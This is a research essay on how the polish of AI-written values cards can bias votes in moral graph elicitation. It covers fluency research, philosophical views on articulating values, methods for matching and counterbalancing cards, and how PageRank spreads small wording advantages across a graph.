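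If a model writes some cards and people write others, the boost no longer cancels out. This could happen if the organisers let participants submit their own text or replaced generated stories with real ones for only some values. The results with Appiah's columns allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose 15 voters chose between a card by GPT-4 and one by an expert, and votes split as they did for advice. GPT-4's card would win about 61% of the time if voters did not know the source and about 40% if they did.

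Changing the model would create a similar mixture. Because the system keeps the first wording it has for each value, a graph that began with GPT-4 and continued with a newer model would contain cards by both. Even two models from the same family differed noticeably in the experiment by Garcia and colleagues. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when one of the sources was text-davinci-002 and 71% when one was the later text-davinci-003.

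Most of the models in these studies, including GPT-4, are old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may be better at correcting grammar without changing the argument. They may also write more persuasively, which would increase the gap between their cards and the ones people write.

Greater accuracy could also make a model less popular with its users. When Röttger and colleagues trained a system to choose versions that distorted writers' opinions less, writers became less willing to accept the results. In a separate test, readers found AI writing more persuasive when it was more distorted. A team that chose its model by how many participants approved of their cards, or by how many voters the cards persuaded, could therefore choose one that describes people's values less accurately.

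## Whether good expression is itself evidence of wisdom

A voter who prefers the better written of two values cards may have a good reason. People who have thought hard about something can often explain it well, so a clear card might indicate a well-considered value. If so, a method that removed every advantage of good writing would discard evidence. What a method should hold constant depends on when good wording is evidence about a value and when it only makes the value more attractive.

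### When ease is a sign of truth

Most psychologists who study fluency treat its influence on belief as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argued that people are often right to trust fluency. They adopted the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that people have good grounds for a belief if the mental process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, and they took "often enough" to mean more often than chance.

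Their argument is mainly about the ease that comes from repetition. Suppose someone has met 100 statements before, and 90 of them are true. They can't tell which, but because all the statements feel easy, they accept 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. (The 60% is realistic, since students in one experiment called repeated statements true 58.7% of the time.) They accept 54 true statements and reject 4 false ones, so 58 of their 100 judgments are right, compared with about 50 if they had tossed a coin.

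The person does better than the coin whenever more than half of the statements are true. Reber and Unkelbach think more than half usually are, because people mostly say what they believe and tend to repeat a true statement more often than any one false version of it.

This doesn't yet help a voter who has to choose between two values. The person in the example can't use ease to tell the 90 true statements from the 10 false ones, because all of them feel equally easy. They do well only because most of what they hear is true. For ease to help the voter, the wiser value must be the easier one to read more often than its rival is.

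Suppose the wiser value in a pair has an easy card 60% of the time and the other value has one 40% of the time. When only one of the two cards is easy, it belongs to the wiser value in about 69% of cases, so a voter with no other information should choose the value with the easy card. If both values have easy cards equally often, the figure is 50% and ease doesn't help the voter choose.

Nobody seems to have measured these rates for values. Reber and Unkelbach say their defence is harder to extend to opinions, which often have no clear outside standard. They suggest that people who live in a monarchy may be more likely to call it a good form of government because the idea is familiar. Familiar opinions could still be right for the culture that holds them, since customs can make a belief work in practice. For instance, trusting strangers is wiser where most people are honest. But ease would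 then be a guide to what suits one's own society, and a moral graph may have to guide a chatbot used in many societies.

Polished wording and repetition make a text easy to read in different ways, but according to Reber and Unkelbach, people seem unable to tell the two kinds of ease apart. A well-written sentence can therefore benefit from the trust that familiar statements have earned, even if nobody has read it before.

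### Values that change when people describe them

Charles Taylor's philosophy, which moral graph elicitation draws on, treats wording as more than a clue to wisdom. Taylor uses the term "strong evaluation" for judging some desires worthier than others. Meijer (2018), *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, gives the example of someone eating ice cream on a beach who sees a child drowning. Choosing vanilla over strawberry depends only on what the person feels like, but choosing to save the child over finishing the ice cream involves a judgment of worth.

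Taylor argued in the 1970s that people partly form their sense of what is worthy by putting it into words, so finding the right description is part of coming to have the value. Someone who vaguely admires a friend for staying calm in arguments may try to listen longer if they come to describe the calm as patience. If they describe it as detachment, they may instead try to care less about the outcome, or stop admiring the calm.

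As Meijer shows, Taylor insisted that when people make strong evaluations, they claim to track something real, so they can be wrong. He regretted the word "evaluation" because it suggests that people create their values by choosing them. A description can therefore shape a value and still be more or less accurate about what matters.

Whole societies can go through something similar. In *Moral Articulation* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Congdon examines how people came to use the terms "genocide", invented in 1942, and "sexual harassment", which dates from 1975. Congdon argues that such terms can reshape the experiences they describe, and that this is compatible with moral truth. The term "sexual harassment" allowed a woman who had thought of her boss's advances as her own bad luck to see them as a wrong that other women also suffered, and to complain about them as such.

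Klingefjord and colleagues give a more practical reason to take articulate descriptions seriously. They argue that people learn what a value directs their attention to only by regularly living by it. A rousing speech can get someone to repeat a slogan, but it is less likely to teach them what to look for when a friend asks for advice. A detailed list of what to look for would then be evidence that someone has lived by the value. This is a good argument when people write their own lists, but GPT-4 can supply four plausible items for a value that nobody has lived by.

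### Insight that needs a particular form

Some philosophers think that certain moral insights are lost when the style changes. Paraphrasing Cora Diamond in *New Literary History*, Martha Nussbaum (1983) wrote that a novel can make a claim about human life that can't simply be paraphrased in any other kind of text. A plain, abstract style can suggest that life's complexity is reducible, even if the writer denies this.

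Nussbaum (1990) developed the idea in *Love's Knowledge*, arguing that ethical understanding involves emotion as well as intellect and gives a kind of priority to perceiving particular people and situations. According to a *Philosophy Now* review, she believes that only novels like Henry James's have the emotional force, subtlety and imagination that moral life calls for.

If she is right, the format of a values card favours some values over others. A card about balancing honesty with tact could warn in one item that no rule settles when to speak, but a list of four short items would still look like a set of rules. A value such as "Epistemic Humility" loses less in this format, because someone can follow much of it by checking the strength of their evidence. Giving every card the same format removes some differences in presentation but could still favour values that fit into lists.

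Nussbaum's argument gives little support to these transition stories, though. A long novel can show how a person's judgment holds up in many situations, including some that embarrass them. The story about discipline and curiosity is far shorter and ends by stating its lesson. Skilful fiction can also make a bad value attractive, so literary form doesn't guarantee insight, even if some insights can only be expressed that way.

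Style and content are probably inseparable only to a degree. If they were always inseparable, every rewording would create a new value, and presentation effects would be impossible by definition. But it is hard to believe that correcting a spelling mistake on a values card creates a new value. Short lists of things to attend to also lose much less when paraphrased than *The Golden Bowl* does.

### When every value can sound good

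Good expression is useful evidence of wisdom only while poor values are harder to express well than good ones. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that their defence fails for advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat a message to make it believable, whether or not it is true. Language models create the same problem for polished writing. If a model makes 95% of cards easy to read, however wise the value is, only about one pair in ten will contain an easy card and a difficult one, and the easy card will belong to the wiser value in half of those pairs.

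People can sometimes ignore a cue when they know what produced it. Reber and Unkelbach describe research in which German students were better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, and larger cities tend to be better known. But people who recognise Chernobyl's name don't conclude that it is large, because they know why it is famous. Voters who know that a model wrote every card could discount polish in the same way, but they would first have to notice which phrases were influencing them.

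Rewarding good expression would also be unfair to less articulate participants. *Beyond Words* (Ebels-Duggan, 2017) points out that people need education and a great deal of practice to say what they value about something. Röttger and colleagues found that writers seemed better educated to readers when a model had helped them. If participants wrote their own cards and voters rewarded fluent prose, a retired builder's value could lose to a lawyer's even if both would lead people to act equally well. Someone writing in their second language would have the same disadvantage.

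Education may improve people's values as well as their prose. A nurse's training, for example, may teach them to check whether a patient has understood the risks of an operation. But that improvement would appear in what the nurse pays attention to, and voters can judge that directly instead of relying on the nurse's grammar.

Even when GPT-4 writes all the cards in a similar style, less articulate participants may still be at some disadvantage because their cards may be less accurate. If a participant gives short or confused answers in the interview, the model has to fill in more, so the card may contain more of the model's ideas and fewer of the participant's. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people whose first message was more ideological felt just as well represented as the others. This is reassuring about people who start with slogans, but such people can be fluent, so a comparison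 by schooling and first language would be more informative about less articulate participants.

The last objection is that if voters' verdict on a value changes when only the wording does, they can't be judging the value alone. This doesn't show that they were unreasonable. Someone who sees a single muddled card may sensibly suspect muddled thinking, just as an employer may suspect carelessness when a job application is full of mistakes.

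Unlike that voter, researchers who have both versions know that the muddled wording can be fixed without changing the value, so for them it is not evidence of which value is wiser. A method should therefore correct for the wording even when voters were right to consider it, given what they knew.

### Three rewritten cards

The table shows three items that someone might rewrite. The first two are invented, and the third starts from the "Inspiring Discipline" card.

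| Case | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A clumsy statement of a sound value | "WHEN he is asking, I am not too quick with answer" | "MOMENTS when he asks me something and I can wait before answering" |
| An elegant statement of a shallow value | "MOMENTS when a soft silence is kinder than a hard truth" | "TIMES when I could keep quiet to avoid upsetting someone" |
| A rewrite that reveals a distinction | "STRATEGIES for instilling discipline" | "STRATEGIES he could keep using when nobody is checking" |

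A parent who followed either version of the first item would give the boy time to work something out, so voters who thought less of the clumsy version would be reacting to its grammar.

Ebels-Duggan explains how someone who writes such a sentence could have excellent reasons for their value. She compares a student who believes Shakespeare is a great writer because his name is on a list with one who has come to love the plays. The second student has better grounds but may be unable to say what makes the plays great. She thinks many of people's central commitments are like this, including love and most religious commitments. Being able to state one's reasons is neither necessary nor sufficient for having good ones. So voters also shouldn't take clumsy wording as a sign of good reasons, since someone who can't explain their love may still choose the wrong person to marry.

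Clumsy wording matters if readers misunderstand it. Some might take the first version to mean that the parent should speak slowly. Correcting the wording would then change what those readers do, so voters would be right to judge the two versions differently. Whoever wrote the card can say which meaning they intended.

The elegant item's pleasing contrast between "soft" and "hard" could, by Schwarz's account, make it seem truer. But someone who lived by it might say nothing to a friend whose business is failing until the friend's savings are gone. The plain version makes that danger easier to see.

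The plain version, however, leaves out a condition. The elegant version applies only when silence really is kinder, and the difficult part is deciding when it is. A third version could keep this condition without the rhythm: "TIMES when keeping quiet would be kinder than telling the truth". If voters like it as much as the elegant version but reject the plain one, they were probably responding to the promise of kindness. If they like only the elegant version, they were probably responding to its style.

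The third rewrite differs because it rules out some of what the first wording allowed. "Strategies for instilling discipline" could mean checking the boy's homework every night or helping him plan his own evenings. Nightly checks may work well for as long as the parent keeps them up, but they don't fit the rewrite. A voter who prefers the rewrite may have noticed that the aim was for the boy to manage without his parents, which is the kind of gain in wisdom a moral graph should record.

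It remains unclear whose value the new wording describes. The person who wrote the first card may read it and feel that it describes what they had cared about all along. Taylor could accept this and add that the new words helped shape what that person cared about. If the person does not recognise the value, it is a different one and should have its own card.

### Where to draw the line

These cases suggest treating clarity as part of a card's content if it changes what someone would do, and as presentation if it changes only how the text feels. Voters should be free to respond to the first kind, but a method should hold the second constant. The test with chatbot replies, suggested earlier for decorative details, can often tell them apart.

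The rule should apply only to what someone would do if they were already trying to follow the card, because even a font can change what people are willing to do, as Song and Schwarz found with exercise instructions. Wording that only makes people keener to try counts as presentation. Inspiring wording matters for people, since a value that nobody feels like living by does little good, but a moral graph is meant to guide a chatbot, which doesn't need inspiration to act.

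A harder problem is that two people can do the same thing while attending to different things. One person might visit a sick uncle because he is lonely, and another because they promised to. If both sit with him for an hour, their behaviour doesn't reveal that they hold different values. But if the uncle says he would rather sleep, the first person goes home, while the second may feel they should stay for the full hour. Researchers can look for situations that reveal such differences, but they may not think of the right one.

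Vivid wording can also teach people to notice things. A parent who reads about eyes that light up with interest may start watching the boy's face while he plays, and discover that he cares more about building levels than about winning. An experienced teacher would notice this after reading only "signs of interest". Because the vivid phrase changes only what the parent does, it is content for the parent and presentation for the teacher. Reporting how many readers act differently would be more accurate than putting the phrase in one category for everyone.

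Many rewrites also change content and style together. An editor who adds a useful distinction will usually improve the sentence's rhythm as well, so voters who prefer the result could be responding to either change. To find out which, researchers would need a version that keeps the new distinction but words it as awkwardly as the original.

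## Writing competing descriptions that differ only in content

Researchers can try to hold wording constant by writing the cards for two competing values to the same specification before anyone votes. Psychologists have long done something similar with personality tests. Job applicants tend to agree with any statement that makes them look good, so some tests make them choose between about equally flattering statements, such as "I finish what I start" and "I put people at ease". Since neither choice looks much better, applicants have more reason to pick the one that is true of them. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* reports less evidence of faking with this format than with ordinary rating scales.

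Nobody appears to have written values cards this way, but a similar procedure could work for them:

1. List what each value commits a person to attend to or do.
2. Write both cards from these lists, using one template.
3. Ask people who hold each value whether the new card still means what they meant.
4. Have other people rate how clear and eloquent each card is, without judging wisdom.
5. Show the two cards in random positions on the screen.

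### Discipline and curiosity in the same format

The "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity" cards each have about three commitments, not counting repeats. One commitment on the Curiosity card, helping the user spark curiosity in other people, appears only in the summary.

The template should fix the number of items, the length, the reading level, the concreteness of the wording and the number of approving words. Length probably needs the most care. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) had people compare 336 short political arguments and measured seven features of each text, including length, readability and emotional language. Only length clearly mattered, and longer arguments seemed more persuasive. However, participants judged persuasiveness rather than wisdom, and longer arguments may also contain more reasons.

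Here is one possible matched pair:

| | Encouraging Discipline | Encouraging Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | ChatGPT should encourage discipline | ChatGPT should encourage curiosity |
| Item 1 | EXAMPLES of disciplined people who could inspire the user | SIGNS that a subject has made the user curious |
| Item 2 | METHODS the user could use to build discipline | CHANCES to guide the user towards their passions |
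| Item 3 | FEELINGS of achievement after sticking at a task | WAYS the user could spark curiosity in others |

Each list now has 25 words and uses its key word twice, counting "disciplined" and "curious". Each has about two approving words: "inspire" and "achievement" for discipline, and "passions" and "spark" for curiosity. The match isn't perfect. For example, "user" appears three times on one card and twice on the other, compared with four times and once on the original cards.

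The rewrite removed the Curiosity card's most vivid phrase, about the user's eyes lighting up, as intended. But it also removed the word "genuine", which may have been part of the card's content. A user who writes "how interesting" out of politeness isn't genuinely curious, and a chatbot that followed the new card might not look for the difference. The rewrite also moved sparking curiosity in others from the summary to the list, where a chatbot would probably give it more weight.

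The Discipline card no longer covers examples that aren't people, such as an athlete's training schedule. "Build" is more pleasant than "instilling", but a parent who believes children need outside discipline before they can have their own might say the new word leaves out the main idea.

If Curiosity wins fewer votes with the matched cards than with the originals, some of the difference could come from these losses of content rather than from presentation.

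### Values that don't fit the template

Some values lose much more when they are rewritten plainly. A person following the "Embodied Authenticity" card attends to "sensations of openness or constriction" that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying. An editor trying to match the plainness of the cards above might write "SIGNS of whether I agree with what I am saying". But someone with this value listens to their body, and the plain version would suit a person who checks their words against their beliefs.

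Giving every card the same number of items causes a similar problem. A value such as keeping one's promises may involve only one commitment, so an editor would have to invent commitments for its card or remove real ones from its rival's. Letting the cards differ in length seems better. Researchers could also choose a separate template for each pair. The "Embodied Authenticity" card could then keep its descriptions of sensations if the rival card could include equally physical descriptions.

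If no template is fair to both cards in a pair, researchers can hold the vote twice, once with the original cards and once with the rewritten ones. If the arrow points the same way both times, it probably doesn't depend on the features the rewrite changed. If the results differ, researchers can't tell from the votes alone whether the template removed an unfair advantage or part of the value.

### Does the card still mean the same?

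The people who hold a value can best judge whether a rewrite preserves it. Klingefjord and colleagues' criteria for merging near-duplicate cards would also work here. The two cards should direct attention to the same things and be about equally detailed, and each card's author should feel that the other card fully captures what they care about. If the cards still list different things to attend to, both authors should regard the difference as an oversight to correct.

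Asking authors to approve the new card is not enough. When the participant behind "Religious Adherence" objected to the card, the chatbot twice explained how the card would be used and left the text unchanged. A researcher who only counted approvals would have missed that the participant eventually said "yes" with a condition that is missing from the card.

Researchers would learn more by asking authors what the new version adds or leaves out, and revising the card until they report no differences. Researchers could also show some authors a decoy with one commitment changed, such as a Curiosity card that instructs ChatGPT to choose the subjects itself. If most authors approve the decoy too, their approval of the real rewrite is weak evidence that it preserves the original content. When the system has merged many participants' values into one card, several of those participants should check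 it.

Automatic checks take less effort but are less reliable. A program can compare the embeddings of two texts, but "I tell the truth unless it would hurt someone" and "I tell the truth even if it would hurt someone" share nearly all their words and would probably get a high similarity score. A language model might notice the difference, though *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) cites a study in which such models had trouble with opposites and negation. Current models are probably better at this, but they can still reverse a writer's claim while correcting the grammar, so a person should make the final decision.

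### Rating the writing without judging the value

After the authors approve the cards, other people should rate how clear and eloquent each one is. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* recommends a similar order for personality tests, in which designers assess how flattering each statement is before combining statements into choices.

Different people should rate the writing and vote on the values. Someone who has just called a value wise may rate its card as well written for that reason, and someone who has just thought about the writing may discount it when they vote. Each rater should also see only one card from a pair, so that they don't treat the task as a contest between the values. With 100 raters per card and a typical standard deviation of 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, the difference between two average ratings would have a margin of error of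 about 0.36 points, which is small enough to catch a large mismatch but not a subtle one.

According to *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, pairing equally flattering statements in a forced-choice test works only if people agree about which statements are flattering. People often disagree about this when the statements describe values. Suppose religious raters give a card about faithfulness an average of 6 for eloquence, and secular raters give it 4. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the card would average 5, the same as a card that everyone rates at 5, although the two cards match for neither group. Researchers should therefore compare ratings within each group as well as overall.

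Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, found in simulations that forced-choice tests contained the same information as ordinary rating scales, including people's tendency to describe themselves favourably. They doubt that the forced-choice format itself helps much, and recommend rewording the statements so that high and low scores on a trait sound about equally desirable.

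Making voters choose between two cards probably won't stop flattering words from influencing them, but neutral wording is harder to write for values than for personality traits. An introvert can be described without praise, but a value is by definition something a person cherishes, so a card without any warmth may describe it badly. It is more realistic to make both cards about equally approving than to remove the approval.

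The ratings may also reflect raters' own values, since people who admire curiosity may find almost any description of it eloquent. Raters can more easily compare different wordings of the same value, because their opinion of that value affects all of them equally. This would show which Curiosity card is the most polished, but not whether it is more polished than the best Discipline card, which no rating seems able to settle completely.

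### Left and right

Voters may favour a card because of where it appears. Suppose 52% of people would call Curiosity wiser if position had no influence, but a card gains four percentage points on the left and loses four on the right. If Curiosity always appears on the right, it gets 48% and loses its majority. If a computer picks the position at random for each voter, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

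Conjoint surveys test many features at once by showing people two options with randomly combined features, such as two job applicants who differ in age, education and experience. Because each feature appears equally often in each position and alongside every other feature, researchers can estimate how much each one changes people's choices on average.

Oh and Demberg re-examined a study that asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The scenarios came in pairs labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and some kinds of people appeared more often under one label than the other, so a model that tended to choose one label could seem to have moral preferences. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios across the labels, some of these preferences disappeared.

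Some studies instead show each pair in both orders, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls standard practice. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), 1,649 people judged ten conflicts between values that an AI assistant might have to weigh, and saw each one twice with left and right reversed. Showing each pair twice also lets researchers check how consistent people are, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it. For values cards, a random position for each voter is simpler and should be enough. Random positions don't change the direction of a transition story, which always ends with one of the two values, so researchers would have to leave the story out or also test it in the opposite direction.

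### Why one matched pair is not enough

Researchers can match only the features they think of. When Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4's texts with students' texts, they adjusted the line spacing to disguise the remaining difference in length. After they revealed that a machine had written half of the texts, 70% of participants said the two kinds differed in length, and the same share mentioned word choice.

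Garcia and colleagues matched their texts more closely, so their rewritten machine answers no longer differed significantly from human ones in length or number of typos. Participants still identified the source slightly more often than chance, partly by using first-person words as a clue. Two values cards that match on six features could likewise differ on a seventh.

There is also a statistical problem, which the psychologist Herbert Clark made famous in 1973. Suppose an experiment finds that people remember 20 animal names better than 20 tool names. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words, but it doesn't show that animal names in general are easier to remember, because the experimenter may have happened to choose memorable ones. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the argument to Coleman (1964) and notes that it may also apply to faces,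 voices and pictures.

The resulting errors can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson ran simulations and found that common statistical tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. If the intended rate is 5%, at least half of such experiments would find an effect that doesn't exist. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that careful matching and counterbalancing greatly reduce the problem. Matching cards is therefore worthwhile, but it helps only with the features that researchers have matched.

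Blumenau and Lauderdale wrote arguments of 14 types, such as appeals to experts, metaphors and comparisons with other countries, for and against 12 British policies. In 13,268 comparisons, 3,317 people said which of two arguments was more persuasive. Arguments of the same type differed in persuasiveness much more than the types differed on average. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day. A researcher who had tested only one of these policies could have concluded that such comparisons are strong or that they are weak, depending on the policy.

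Those arguments differed in content as well as wording, so results would probably vary less between different wordings of one value, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Suppose that rewording a card typically changes its share of the vote by five percentage points (one standard deviation). A vote between one Discipline card and one Curiosity card would typically miss the average result over many wordings by about seven points, however many people voted. The error would fall to about 3.5 points with four wordings of each value, and to about 2.5 points with eight.

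Researchers should therefore write several independently worded descriptions of each value, all with the same content, and show each voter one description of each value, chosen at random. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, a language model wrote 20 paraphrases of every scenario, but only the AI models in the study answered them. The human participants all read the original wording.

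If one model writes every paraphrase, its slant will be in all of them. For example, if it describes discipline a little coldly, it will probably do so in every version. A better set would come from several people and several models, each working from the list of commitments without seeing the others' cards. Each writer should describe both values, so that a gifted writer doesn't help only one of them. Some should personally favour discipline and others curiosity, because people tend to write better about what they admire.

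### Plain and polished cards

Matching the descriptions is meant to remove the effect of wording, but it doesn't show how large that effect was. To measure it, researchers could write a plain and a polished description of each value and test all four pairings. They would randomly assign each person to read one pairing and say whether Curiosity is wiser than Discipline when motivation is an issue.

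The plain versions could be the matched cards above. The polished ones should have better rhythm and imagery but the same commitments, which is hard to achieve. For example, changing "FEELINGS of achievement after sticking at a task" to "PRIDE in a task seen through to the end" would exclude a boy who practises the piano for an hour, because he has stuck at a task without finishing anything. "The GLOW of achievement after long and patient effort" comes closer to the original meaning.

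The table shows three invented sets of results, as the share of voters who judge Curiosity wiser.

| | Polish helps both values equally | Polish helps only Curiosity | Polish helps Curiosity only against a plain card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cards plain | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only Curiosity polished | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Only Discipline polished | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Both cards polished | 60% | 65% | 60% |
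| Main effect of polishing Curiosity | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Main effect of polishing Discipline | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The main effect of polishing the Curiosity card is Curiosity's average share when its card is polished minus its average share when its card is plain. The interaction shows whether this gain depends on the Discipline card. It is the gain when the Discipline card is polished minus the gain when the Discipline card is plain.

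If polish helps both values equally, matching the cards' style works well, because Curiosity gets 60% whether both cards are plain or both are polished. If polish helps only Curiosity, the choice of style affects the result even when the cards match perfectly. Curiosity then gets 60% with plain cards and 65% with polished ones. Neither figure is obviously right, so researchers should publish both. In general, the difference between the two matched pairings equals the sum of the two main effects.

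The main effects in the last column are the same as in the first, but they are misleading because polishing the Curiosity card gains ten points against a plain rival and nothing against a polished one. This might happen if polish suited curiosity better than discipline, and if voters noticed the style and discounted it once both cards had it.

Researchers who study AI models already use designs like this. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and separately varied whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first and how the answers were labelled. If two of these always changed together, nobody could tell which had affected the answer. Huang also used several equivalent wordings, because a single pair of questions gives a noisy estimate.

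Such designs can detect only the effects of differences between the versions. All four pairings present values as short lists, so the experiment couldn't show whether the list format favours discipline.

### How many votes it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point main effect in a close vote, researchers would need about 1,570 votes with each version of the Curiosity card, polished and plain. That is about 3,140 votes in total, or 785 for each pairing. Researchers could use the same votes to measure the effect of polishing Discipline. Testing this single pair of values would still take more than twice as many votes as the whole moral graph case study could have collected.

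Interactions are harder to detect than main effects because their margin of error is twice as large. With 3,140 votes, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point interaction like the one in the table. A five-point interaction would require about 12,560 votes.

A result for discipline and curiosity might not apply to other values, for the reason Clark gave. Suppose the benefit of polish averages five points but varies between pairs of values with a standard deviation of five points. Researchers who studied five pairs would have less than an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit, however many people voted. If they spread the 3,140 votes over 40 pairs and averaged the gains for both values in each pair, their chance would be about 90%.

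The analysis should account for differences between voters and between texts at the same time. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends multilevel models instead of the older practice of running one test on each participant's average and another on each text's average. For yes-or-no votes, such a model would estimate how much polish changes the odds of a "yes", while allowing for some voters approving more readily than others and some cards getting more yes votes than others of the same kind.

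Preparing the cards might take nearly as many people as the vote. Forty pairs with two versions of each value make 160 cards, not counting paraphrases. If each card needs 100 ratings and each rater can judge 20 cards, that takes 800 raters, compared with about 1,050 voters who vote three times each. Authors would also have to check every card. Researchers with less money could start with arrows that won by only a few votes, because a five-point shift is most likely to reverse those.

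## How wording advantages enter the final ranking and how to estimate them

Even carefully matched cards will usually differ a little in appeal, and nobody matched the cards in the existing moral graph. A small difference can decide an arrow, and the algorithm that ranks values from the arrows can pass the advantage on to other values. Researchers can try to estimate the advantage and subtract it, as the operators of public chatbot rankings already do. For values cards, this works only if voters have seen the same value in more than one wording.

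### From polish to votes

Suppose for now that each voter simply picks the wiser of two values, A and B. A simple model of the vote is

log-odds of choosing A = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + *w*(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>).

- *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the values' underlying standing, meaning how wise voters would judge them if both cards were equally well presented.
- *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> measure how polished the cards are, for example as rated by people who don't vote.
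- *w* is the weight of polish, or how much one extra point of polish adds to the log-odds.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. They are 0 when both choices are equally likely, and log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>) of choosing A. A value's standing can differ from its wisdom, since voters can misjudge a value even when the wording is fair.

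Suppose that curiosity and discipline have equal standing, but the Curiosity card gains 0.2 from more polished wording. Each voter then has about a 55% chance of choosing Curiosity. The table shows how often the Curiosity card wins a majority in this case and when discipline's standing is 0.1 higher.

| Voters | Typical random error in the share | Polished card wins, equal standing | Polished card wins, rival's standing 0.1 higher |
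|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 69% | 60% |
| 101 | 5 points | 84% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 1.6 points | over 99% | 94% |

Random error shrinks as more people vote because their individual quirks cancel out. The advantage from polish stays at five points because it pushes everyone the same way. That advantage is half the size of the random error with 25 voters and three times its size with 1,001. In the last column, voters would favour discipline if the cards were equally polished, but the advantage from polish outweighs that preference, so adding voters makes the wrong result more likely.

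Only a shared bias has this effect. If polish attracted half of the voters and put off the other half equally, the two effects would nearly cancel. An average arrow in the case study could have had at most 15 votes. With that many, the polished card beats a card of equal standing 65% of the time.

### Adapting the model to stories

In moral graph elicitation, voters say whether a person who moved from one value to another became wiser. A story can win approval whichever value it ends with, so the model needs another term, *t*, for the pull of the story:

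log-odds of approving a move from B to A = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + *w*(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>) + *t*.

For a story about the opposite move, both differences change sign but *t* does not. In an earlier invented example, 80% of voters (log-odds 1.39) approved of a move from discipline to curiosity, and 55% of another group (log-odds 0.20) approved of the reverse. If the two stories are equally good, half the difference in log-odds (0.59) is curiosity's advantage, including any advantage from its card, and half the sum (0.79) is the pull of the stories. Without that pull, about 64% of voters would favour curiosity. Researchers who tested only the first story couldn't have separated the two parts.

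Voters can also answer "not sure". The statistical framework of Maia Polo and colleagues can handle this because it treats answers as steps on a scale with cut-offs between them. If the cut-offs are at −0.4 and 0.4, a move with a score of 0 on the right-hand side of the formula would get 40% "no", 20% "not sure" and 40% "yes". A move with a score of 0.6 would get 27% "no", 18% "not sure" and 55% "yes".

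Some chatbot rankings use a simpler method. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare chatbots that AI models had trained, and counted half a vote for each side when a voter chose a tie or thought both answers were bad. This may be reasonable for "not sure", but not for the answer that two values are unrelated, which appears in the earlier report on the trial. A voter who chooses that answer thinks there should be no arrow between them, so researchers should count such votes separately.

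### How PageRank spreads an advantage

Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It scores each value by the share of time a person would spend there while wandering around the moral graph. At each step, they would have a set chance, usually 85%, of following an arrow to a value that voters judged wiser, picking at random if there were several. Otherwise, or if no arrow led onwards, they would jump to a random value.

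The purpose is to let votes build on each other. If some voters judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also count indirectly for D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate. They acknowledge that this assumes judgments of wisdom carry over from one pair to the next, which they think their data support for at least one step.

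A biased vote can also combine with other votes to affect the scores. In a small invented graph, voters clearly judge "Steady Habits" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline", and "Following Passions" wiser than "Igniting Curiosity". Nobody has compared "Steady Habits" with "Following Passions". The only close vote is between "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", and the table shows how its result changes the scores.

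| Value | Curiosity beats Discipline | Discipline beats Curiosity | No arrow between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following Passions | 36% | 24% | 32% |
| Steady Habits | 24% | 36% | 32% |
| Igniting Curiosity | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Inspiring Discipline | 16% | 24% | 18% |

When Curiosity wins, someone who starts at Discipline can reach "Following Passions" in two steps, and is less likely to go to "Steady Habits". So a few well-chosen words on the Curiosity card can put "Following Passions" in first place without any change to its own card or any new votes on it. If researchers trained a chatbot on the top value, the chatbot would advise the parent to begin with the boy's interests instead of a regular routine.

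The effect fades with distance because at most 85% of the wandering follows the arrows at each step. It is large here partly because basic PageRank gives an arrow backed by 51% of the vote the same weight as one backed by 95%. Researchers could instead draw arrows in both directions and weight them by votes. If Curiosity beat Discipline by 55% to 45% and the other two votes were unanimous, "Following Passions" would score 29% and "Steady Habits" 28%.

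PageRank has an advantage when few people know a subject well. In the case study, 60 participants had had an abortion or considered one, and the value they most often described was "Informed Autonomy". As Klingefjord and colleagues added more arrows to the graph, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the method finds expertise. They may be right, but a value can also rise because GPT-4 wrote persuasive stories leading to it or to values that point to it, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

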